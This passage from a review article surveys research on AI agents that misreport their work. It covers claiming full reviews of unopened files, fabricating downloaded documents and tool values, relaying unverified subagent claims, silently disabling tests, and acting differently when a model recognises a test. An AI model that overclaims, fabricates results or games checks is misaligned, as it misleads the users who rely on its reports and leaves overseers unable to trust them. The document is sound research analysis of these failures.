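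The best LLM judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same 10% flag rate, and 58% of its flags were correct. These numbers are not directly comparable with the detector's because the two test sets had different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times the precision (the share of flags that are correct), divided by the recall (the share of false successes caught). It is about 7% for the detector (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is.

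The judge still performs poorly after correcting for the difference. If its hit rates and false-alarm rates stayed the same in a set with 7% false successes, flagging 10% of cases would catch roughly 16% of the false successes, and only about one flag in nine would be correct. The detector would still perform much better, at least in the business whose language it was trained on.

A final experiment changed the agent's wording but not its actions. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite each closing message as a confident report of success. The detector changed its answer to "false success" in 10 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its answer in 11 of 45. Advani concludes that both methods are similarly vulnerable to the rewriting.

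The detector, though, should have changed its answer and flagged all 50 runs, because each one failed but confidently claimed success. It was trained on naturally occurring false successes, whereas these runs still contained the steps of an agent that had noticed its failure. An agent that learned to write more confidently about its failures could evade most of this detector's checks.

### Household tasks without feedback

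A τ²-bench reward combines the quality of the work with other requirements, so it is hard to tell whether a model works badly or reports badly. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores work and reporting separately. Its test, VIGIL, has models control an agent in simulated houses on 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object, moving something or checking whether a lamp is on.

At each step the model sees one image from the agent's point of view. No message confirms that an action worked, so the model has to check the images. It must end with a report that states, for example, "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", which a program compares with the true state of the house. The score W is the share of tasks in which the house reached the required state, and B is the share in which it did and the agent also reported correctly.

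Suppose the task is to switch on a lamp. Chen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- *Missed execution*: the agent never switches the lamp on.
- *Post-attainment drift*: it switches the lamp on but keeps wandering until it runs out of steps.
- *Unsupported commitment*: it reports success while the lamp is off.
- *Verified success*: the lamp is on and the agent reports it.

An ordinary benchmark that counts only fully successful runs would record the first three as the same failure.

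Models that completed similar shares of tasks differed greatly in their reports. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL's main problem was failing to stop. It never sent a report in 201 of the 399 tasks it had completed.

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall. Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three false reports for every verified success. The gap between W and B obscures this problem. It was only about 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4, because a model that rarely completes a task has few successes to misreport.

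In 65% to 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, the agent had made no measurable progress, not even by moving closer to the object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the scene, or may report success to end the task regardless of the evidence. Their test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

To test whether clumsy movement was to blame, the researchers gave the agents two extra signals, one for when an object was out of reach and one for when the path was blocked. Neither signal revealed whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro's B score rose by 13 points and its false reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its B score rose by less than one point, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in more than half of the tasks. Knowing that an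 action was blocked helped the models that already reported carefully and did little for the others.

These rates do not apply to a support agent that receives a reply from every tool, because VIGIL deliberately withholds such replies. It also covers only simulated houses and requires a report, which may itself cause some errors. Its more general result is that doing a task and recognising that it is done are separate abilities, so a model can improve at one without the other.

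### Completion without a check on the message

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* covers a larger set of business tasks, which agents complete unevenly. In its opening example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. ThinkingBox catches this by comparing the final records with those the task required. It accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the right result.

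The test has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft ran each task 20 times with each of 12 models and reset the records before every run. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65% of runs. It passed 91% of the tasks at least once but only 25% all 20 times. A developer who sees such an agent succeed once has therefore learned little about whether it will succeed for the next customer.

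The revised version of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) adds newer models. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs, barely more than GPT-5.4, but it passed every run on 47.5% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of runs.

Microsoft assigned each failed run to one main category. On average across the models, 77.5% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. In 12.1% the agent made an incorrect change, such as updating the wrong record. In 2.5% it never attempted the required change, and in 7.9% the main fault was in its response to the customer.

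That last figure does not measure how often agents falsely report success. If a tool fails and the agent carries on as though it had worked, the run counts under tool errors, whatever the agent tells the customer. Li and colleagues also explain that 477 of the 507 tasks do not check the final message, so an agent that makes the right change and then misdescribes it passes those tasks. The quiet-room story is clearly a false success, but the scores measure only how often the work gets done. In the 30 tasks that do check the message, a judge model answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent said that a quiet room was subject to availability.

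### Right result, wrong procedure

An airline agent that pays a refund without checking whether the ticket is refundable may happen to be right, but could wrongly refund the next customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how many rewarded runs contain this kind of fault, which they call corrupt success.

In the study, three models attempted the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A GPT-5 judge read each run alongside the policy and the expected result, checking for broken rules, misstated policies, invented data, claims that did not match the agent's actions, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes had at least one of these faults. When runs with faults counted as failures, Mistral-Large-3's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 68% to 16%, and GPT-5's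 fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but below it on the stricter one.

The GPT-5 judge did much better than Advani's judges. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. GPT-5 looked for specific faults, many of them visible in the transcript, such as a sentence that contradicts the written policy, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded. The manual check also covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it could not measure how many corrupt runs GPT-5 missed.

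The percentages also depend on how strict the rules are, because a single fault disqualifies a run, whether it is an unauthorised refund or one unanswered question. In *Willful Disobedience*, AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect reward. The reward does not penalise faults such as missing confirmations and skipped checks. These runs left the customer with the right result, so they are a poor measure of how many people an agent misleads.

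Some corrupt successes do contain false claims of completion. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never made the tool call. Such a run can still earn a reward if the correct outcome was to change nothing. For example, an agent might promise a refund that the policy forbids and never issue it, which leaves the database as the benchmark requires but the customer expecting money that won't arrive. A count like Advani's misses this case because it looks for false claims only among failed runs.

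## How accurate are agents' accounts of their own work?

The false successes counted so far came from simulated companies, whose final records a program could inspect. In ordinary use, there may be no such record, or nobody may look at it, so the agent's account of its own steps becomes the main evidence that a task is finished. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to compare last month's 200 refunds with its bank and Stripe statements and list any that came back. The agent compares 80, finds no problem and writes that it has checked all 200. If the customer's $80 refund is among the 120 it skipped, the shop has less reason to look for it because the agent reported checking every refund.

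*Overclaiming* means reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. A program can detect it by comparing the agent's report with the log of its tool calls, without access to the bank. An agent can overclaim even if the result it reports is correct, as it would be if the other 120 refunds had all arrived.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five long reviewing jobs. For the two document jobs, agents had to plan a software team's next work period from 519 files and vet 240 mathematical proofs. For the three code jobs, they had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each prompt required a short brief and a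 statement of how the agent had scoped its review.

The agents could have read every file in each job. Their tools worked, and for the eight proprietary models the researchers confirmed that the files fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

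To find out which files an agent had read, a program searched the agent's tool output for lines that appeared in only one file. One such line was enough to count the file as opened. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files. This comparison is much easier than the job Advani gave to judges, who had to work out from a conversation whether a task had succeeded.

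The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. In the payments service, one function checked the user's permission for only the first account in a batch and then changed every account. In the planning documents, a nightly backup reported success although its remote stage had not worked for weeks.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
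|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed to have read them all | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading if it claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Overall, 55% of runs produced a misleading report.

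Some of the claims were far from true. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the only planted defect its review missed. The same model could also report its work carefully. After reading 74 proofs line by line, it told the user that 113 unread proofs in one folder were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

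An omission is harder to judge than a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had opened only 136. The prompt included a question about how the agent had scoped its review, so an agent that sampled had been invited to say so. This holds even where sampling is sensible, as it may be for a planning brief based on a collection of 519 documents.

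Readers who reject the broader category can count only explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete reviews. Using this narrower count changes some models' results a great deal. Grok-4.6, for example, made an explicit false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 54.

When agents explicitly claimed to have read every file, at least 53% of the claims were false: 409 runs made the claim falsely, and at most 366 could have made it truthfully. The true share is probably higher, because an agent could open a file without reading all of it. For example, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the lenient rule counted this run among the 366.

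The judge assessed each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only omitted the gap, which does not affect the combined figure. The judge could still have repeated the same mistake each time, but it only had to compare the report with a list of unopened files.

### Missed defects

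Smyth and colleagues found that agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in reviews where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32.4% when they had opened every file. The unread files explain most of this difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read every line needed to identify them, but only 1.8% when they had not.

The honest but incomplete reviews missed the most defects, at 76.8%. Many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. Honesty did not make these reviews any better, but it let the user know that someone still had to read the rest. A user who is falsely told that a review is complete doesn't get that warning. If the shop's agent admits that it compared only 80 refunds, somebody can check the other 120.

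### Delegating to other agents

Some agents can start *subagents*, other agents that each do part of the work. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, telling them to use subagents in half the runs and to work alone in the other half.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
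| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty, because a larger share of the remaining incomplete reviews was misleading. But users received fewer misleading reports with subagents, as the last row (calculated from their counts) shows, because far more of the reviews were complete. The shares of incomplete reviews that were misleading also come from different sets of runs, since subagents finished many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and the ones left over may have been unusual.

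Delegation also makes it less clear which agent is at fault. A main agent may receive only a subagent's summary, with no record of the files the subagent opened. If the summary wrongly claims full coverage, the main agent can repeat the error without having any evidence against it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and the tests run before its release. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

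### How far the rates apply

OverclaimBench covers only five jobs, which its designers made demanding because smaller and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the jobs mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Smyth and colleagues therefore warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. For example, an agent that issues one refund has far less tedious work to skip than one that reviews 519 documents.

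The rate appears much lower in everyday coding work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In some, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. This does not contradict the OverclaimBench results, because the 2% counts only severe cases and many of the sessions may have been easy to complete. At that rate, a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a week would still get about 20 severe misreports a week.

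### Broken tools and files that do not exist

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined what agents report when they cannot do what the user asked, whereas the OverclaimBench jobs were tedious but possible. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. Each task contained one of five obstacles.

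| Obstacle | Conduct the study counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without mentioning this | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named one is nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 3–90% |
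| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | About 60% | 0–83% |

In the worst cases, the agent fabricated the document it had been asked to find. The user had asked it to find a file online, save it under a given name and answer questions about it. When the agent couldn't download the file, it invented the contents, including medical records and policy reports, and saved them under the requested name. It then read the file back and analysed it as if it were the original. Agents fabricated a file in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and in about 45% of the tasks where the document did not exist.

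A fabricated file is a more serious problem than a false statement because it can also pass a check. A user who looks in the folder will find a file with the right name and plausible contents, and a program that checks for the file to confirm the download would record a success. Someone would have to compare the contents with the source, or notice that no download took place, to detect the fabrication.

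The study used a lenient standard, counting a run as fabrication only if neither the agent's reply nor the file itself hinted that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but it consistently labelled them, so its fabrication rate was zero when the document did not exist. However, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of the tasks with no download tool.

The wording of the tasks accounted for part of the problem. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left no obvious place for "I could not open the file". Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models with high rates of unreported failures, and the rates fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rates on the file-reading tasks fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

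Both changes helped considerably, but neither came close to solving the problem. Requiring an agent to reply in a strict format, usually so that other software can read the answer, may therefore suppress reports of failure. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### Is this deception?

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their formal definition is

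Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what the agent did. The function Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds exactly when the task looks successful from the report but failed according to the record. The formula doesn't include what the agent believed or intended, so an agent that honestly mistook a failure for a success and reported it as one would also satisfy the inequality.

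The best evidence that agents knowingly misreport their work comes from their logs. In one task, an agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto and logged "Dose found: None", then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues interpret such logs as a sign that the agent often knows it lacks the information. The logs show that the evidence was in the text the model had read, but not that the model took account of it when writing the answer or aimed to mislead. The researchers accept that the behaviour can arise without any objective to deceive, for example when a model treats an error message as a minor glitch and carries on.

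OverclaimBench can't settle whether agents know their claims are false either. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming without reference to intent, and they did not ask the agents what they knew. Some of their examples look more like confusion than concealment. When they gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs it restated the step correctly, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

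*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes cases where models wrote misleading reports, often with no plan to deceive in their written reasoning. A typical line of that reasoning is "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether such reports reflect deceptive intent or a habit that happens to produce false statements.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a similar case in which agents emailed people about a tool they had built. Over dozens of emails, the agents came to claim that the charity Heifer International had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. One agent's memory notes contained both the claim of support and a record of the rejection that contradicted it. AI Digest found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in the agents' reasoning and suggests that the models held contradictory beliefs without noticing.

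If an agent's written reasoning contains no plan to mislead, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't intend to, because the reasoning may leave out some of what shaped the answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes some sessions in which agents reasoned that they should not disable tests, then disabled them without saying so. These transcripts are more incriminating because they show that the agent had produced a reason against the action before hiding it.

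"Deception" may therefore fit some individual runs, but the published rates do not measure it. "Overclaiming" and "unreported failure" describe what the studies counted and leave out nothing the user needs to know. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. If a model has lost track of which files it opened, showing it a list of them at the end of the run should make its report more accurate. But a model that is trying to appear successful may still write a misleading report that doesn't contradict the list.

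### What developers publish about their own models

Developers now track their agents' false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Naming the problem has made it possible to compare one release with the next, but the results depend heavily on the test.

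Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all runs and in 74% of the runs where its review was incomplete. Both results can be correct, since summarising coding work and reviewing hundreds of files are different tasks, but a buyer who saw only the 4.6% figure would expect far more accurate reports than the model gave in the file reviews.

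Honesty can also improve in some situations but not others. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models, because it more often follows some instructions from application developers to say things it knows are false. Overclaiming is different because nobody has asked for the false statement.

OpenAI's broadest comparison, in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, covers many kinds of misaligned behaviour. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't show whether overclaiming fell by the same amount. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, meaning its misbehaviour is harder to detect, so part of the drop could come from missed cases.

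Developers have also begun to publish individual cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and disclose unexpected behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. The cases involve models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports can show how a failure unfolded, but six selected cases are not a basis for estimating how often it happens.

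Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which adds uncertainty to results from both developers and outsiders. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The share for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, published rates understate overclaiming in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit the effect with neutral prompts and ordinary software, and regard their own rates as a lower bound if models overclaim more when they believe nobody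 is watching.

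## Does the agent lack the information to know better?

Some false reports occur because nothing the agent's tools returned suggested a failure. In an *unsignalled failure*, a tool call fails but its reply still carries a success status, as when Slack returns code 200 for a message it never posted. Experiments from 2026 show that agents report these failures far less honestly than failures that come with an error message. Missing information doesn't explain every false report, though, because agents sometimes claim success after reading evidence that they failed.

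### Replies with no usable value

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records in 16 kinds of company system, such as bank accounts, stock levels and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, for example the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying could not help.

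The researchers sorted the responses into four groups. In the examples below, the tool has returned the garbled text "#Zx!!" instead of a balance.

| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no value and truthfully explains why | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
| Unfaithful refusal | Gives no value and invents a reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
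| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. Sethi and colleagues calculated it for the 688 questions that matched the tool's stated purpose. On the other 336, a model that said it could not look up the value might have been telling the truth.

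The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The dishonest rate was 14.10% overall but depended heavily on the type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
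| Garbled text | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The 45.3% is the worst case. The average for the six types with an "ok" status is 18.8%, so the model usually reported failures honestly even when the status didn't signal them.

Some of the fabrications would probably not fool anyone. Sethi and colleagues count both "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented $4,182.30 as fabrications, and they don't give separate rates for the two kinds. The highest fabrication rates are for redacted and garbled replies, which are also the ones that contain meaningless text the model can repeat.

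### A line for reporting failure

Many developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made harness that comes with its own prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts and measured dishonesty rates of 24.67% for CrewAI, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 12.06% for smolagents. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a simpler procedure that included the out-of-scope questions, so they are not directly comparable with the 14.10%. A neutral prompt that didn't mention tool output still produced a rate of 10.17%.

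The researchers then added a short instruction to their own prompt. Before answering, the model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). The rate was 4.51% and 6.54% with two other instructions that told the model to check the reply but gave it no failure status to declare.

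Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an approved alternative to answering, and other evidence supports this. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect result often gave a number anyway. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Guo and colleagues' agents also reported more failures once they no longer had to answer in a fixed format.

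However, the successful instruction not only offered an alternative but also listed errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as reasons to write FAILED. These match most of the benchmark's failure types, so the list may account for part of the improvement. Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would do very well. The results therefore do not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good reply.

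The instruction also lowered dishonest rates with the three framework prompts, but only to about 4% to 6%. The status line could be useful to other software. More than 99% of the responses with a FAILED status were honest, while nearly half of those that omitted the line were fabrications.

Most of these results come from one model released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight OpenAI models completed a smaller set of tests. They also fabricated less when told to verify the reply. Another Gemini model assigned the labels, and one person checked a sample of 30.

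### Error messages do not always prevent fabrication

The 0.0% rate after an error message does not hold for all agents. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail partway through. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs still ended with a fabricated answer.

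In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the tool's reply, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained plausible but incomplete data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit denial. The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs, almost as often as with incomplete data (37%).

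In one run, an agent was asked to total a company's revenue, but its tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. Incomplete data was the most harmful fault in this study, but among the unsignalled failures that Sethi and colleagues tested, cut-off replies caused the fewest dishonest responses. This is probably because their cut-off replies were visibly missing the value the agent needed, while a table with half its rows missing can look complete.

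This also limits how much an instruction can help. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%, but with incomplete data it stayed at about 40%. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows cannot report them, and it would presumably also write "retrieval_status: OK".

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice a fault. Six models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool's reply contained an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values they recognised. Prompting the models to check each result made no difference.

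The two studies have conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

### Tools that change something

Sethi and colleagues' tools only look up information. Their result may not apply to an agent that sends messages, pays refunds or deletes files, because a tool's reply to such an action may contain only a success status.

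*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested one such action, changing a flight reservation in the simulated airline from τ-bench. The harness blocked the change but returned "success", and the agent could discover the problem by reading the reservation again. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, each attempted only tasks they had already solved without the fault. The paper's counts for the 141 main runs break down as follows.

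| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Some agents relied on the false "success", for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Every agent that had not looked at the reservation first did this, compared with 30% of those that had. GPT-5.6 Luna looked first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30.

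The researchers also removed a cue that had prompted agents to read the reservation again. Across 115 pairs of runs, agents relied on the false "success" in 76 runs with the cue and in all 115 without it. This is good evidence that many false reports come from missing information, at least for reservations. Similar experiments with payments and deletions would show whether agents look more carefully when mistakes are more serious.

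Tools outside the laboratory also fail this way. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to save a technical report containing a partly redacted access key. A safety filter in the host software mistook the redacted key for a real one and blocked the file without a message.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analysed 22 incidents in a continuously running personal assistant. In one, the system stored a web error page as news, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". A person reading the output was the first to notice about 70% of the silent failures, while most automated checks still showed no problem. The study covers one system and includes only incidents with a silent phase, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

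### Effects that arrive later

Sometimes the information doesn't exist yet when the agent writes its report. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a mirror-coating machine. Each command returns as soon as the control software accepts it. If a safety system then refuses the command, the refusal appears only in an event log, which the agent must read separately. An emergency stop also returns long before the machine is safe, because shutdown takes about 30 seconds. In one case, the software accepted a command to switch on a power supply and then discarded it without logging anything.

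Checking once may not be enough either. In a test from *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden program restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after making a test write that succeeded before the fault returned. A refund can likewise look fine on the day and come back three weeks later.

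An agent that checks too early may also mistake a successful action for a failure and repeat it, because some databases take time to display an update. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such delays along with lost replies and partial updates. When faults were most frequent, agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in 72% of runs of a task that included sending a welcome message, compared with 20% when software checked the result before any retry. The researchers had told the first group not to check, so the 72% reflects the risk of that policy rather than how agents would behave if left to decide.

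### No tool for looking at the result

An agent may also have no way to check, for example after a refund request times out. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem in terms of what the agent observes, O. Applied to the refund, it is

O(refund created) = O(refund not created).

The two cases call for different actions but look the same to the agent, so reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right choice. The agent needs either a tool that shows whether the refund exists or an idempotency key.

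Wang gave three models tasks in which a tool's reply sometimes misreported the outcome, and varied whether they could check the actual state. The ability to check reduced incorrect final claims by 47.9 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these errors by reporting more cautiously.

An agent without such a tool can still avoid a false claim by writing "I requested the refund and could not confirm it."

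### Claims from memory and from other agents

Long tasks can exceed a model's context window. Many harnesses then replace the earlier transcript with a summary (called compaction) or save notes for a later session. If the summary reads "refund paid", the agent that continues the work may not have Stripe's original reply, which showed only that it had accepted the refund request.

A summary can introduce the false claim itself. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) reports that one model, when rewriting its notes, stated that an earlier revision was complete, although nothing in the notes supported this. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that compression can turn a tentative conclusion into a flat statement and remove its source. In all five models tested, a single wrong memory then affected every later step.

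*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied coding agents after compaction, when a summary had replaced their earlier context. With one method of summarising, 31 of 35 agents mentioned the compaction or described their earlier work as something they had been told about. Even so, agents accepted the summary's conclusion that they could not intercept a program's copy function, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that this was impossible. Other agents in the study marked inherited claims as needing verification. Knowing that a claim is second-hand can therefore prompt an agent to check it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

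Delegation creates a similar gap, though there is less evidence for it. Anthropic remarks that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, but this doesn't show how often it happens or how much harm it does.

*Async-RBench* (2026) documents a related failure. The main agent gave its final answer after one subagent had delivered a validation report, but while another still held a set of plans that the task required. This shut down the second subagent before it could deliver them. When the same model received both sets of plans together, it completed the task.

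### The agent that logged itself out

In all of these cases, the agent lacked information, but a test of a browser agent shows that having the right information may not be enough. A developer asked an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B to log in to a practice website, where a "Logout" link on the page would prove that the login had worked.

The agent entered a username and password and clicked "Login". The "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly noted that this indicated a successful login. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

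The page had shown the agent's status accurately at every step, and the agent had interpreted it correctly a moment earlier. The agent falsely claimed success in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% across sessions. Mistral Small saw the same page, drew the same conclusion from the "Logout" link and stopped there.

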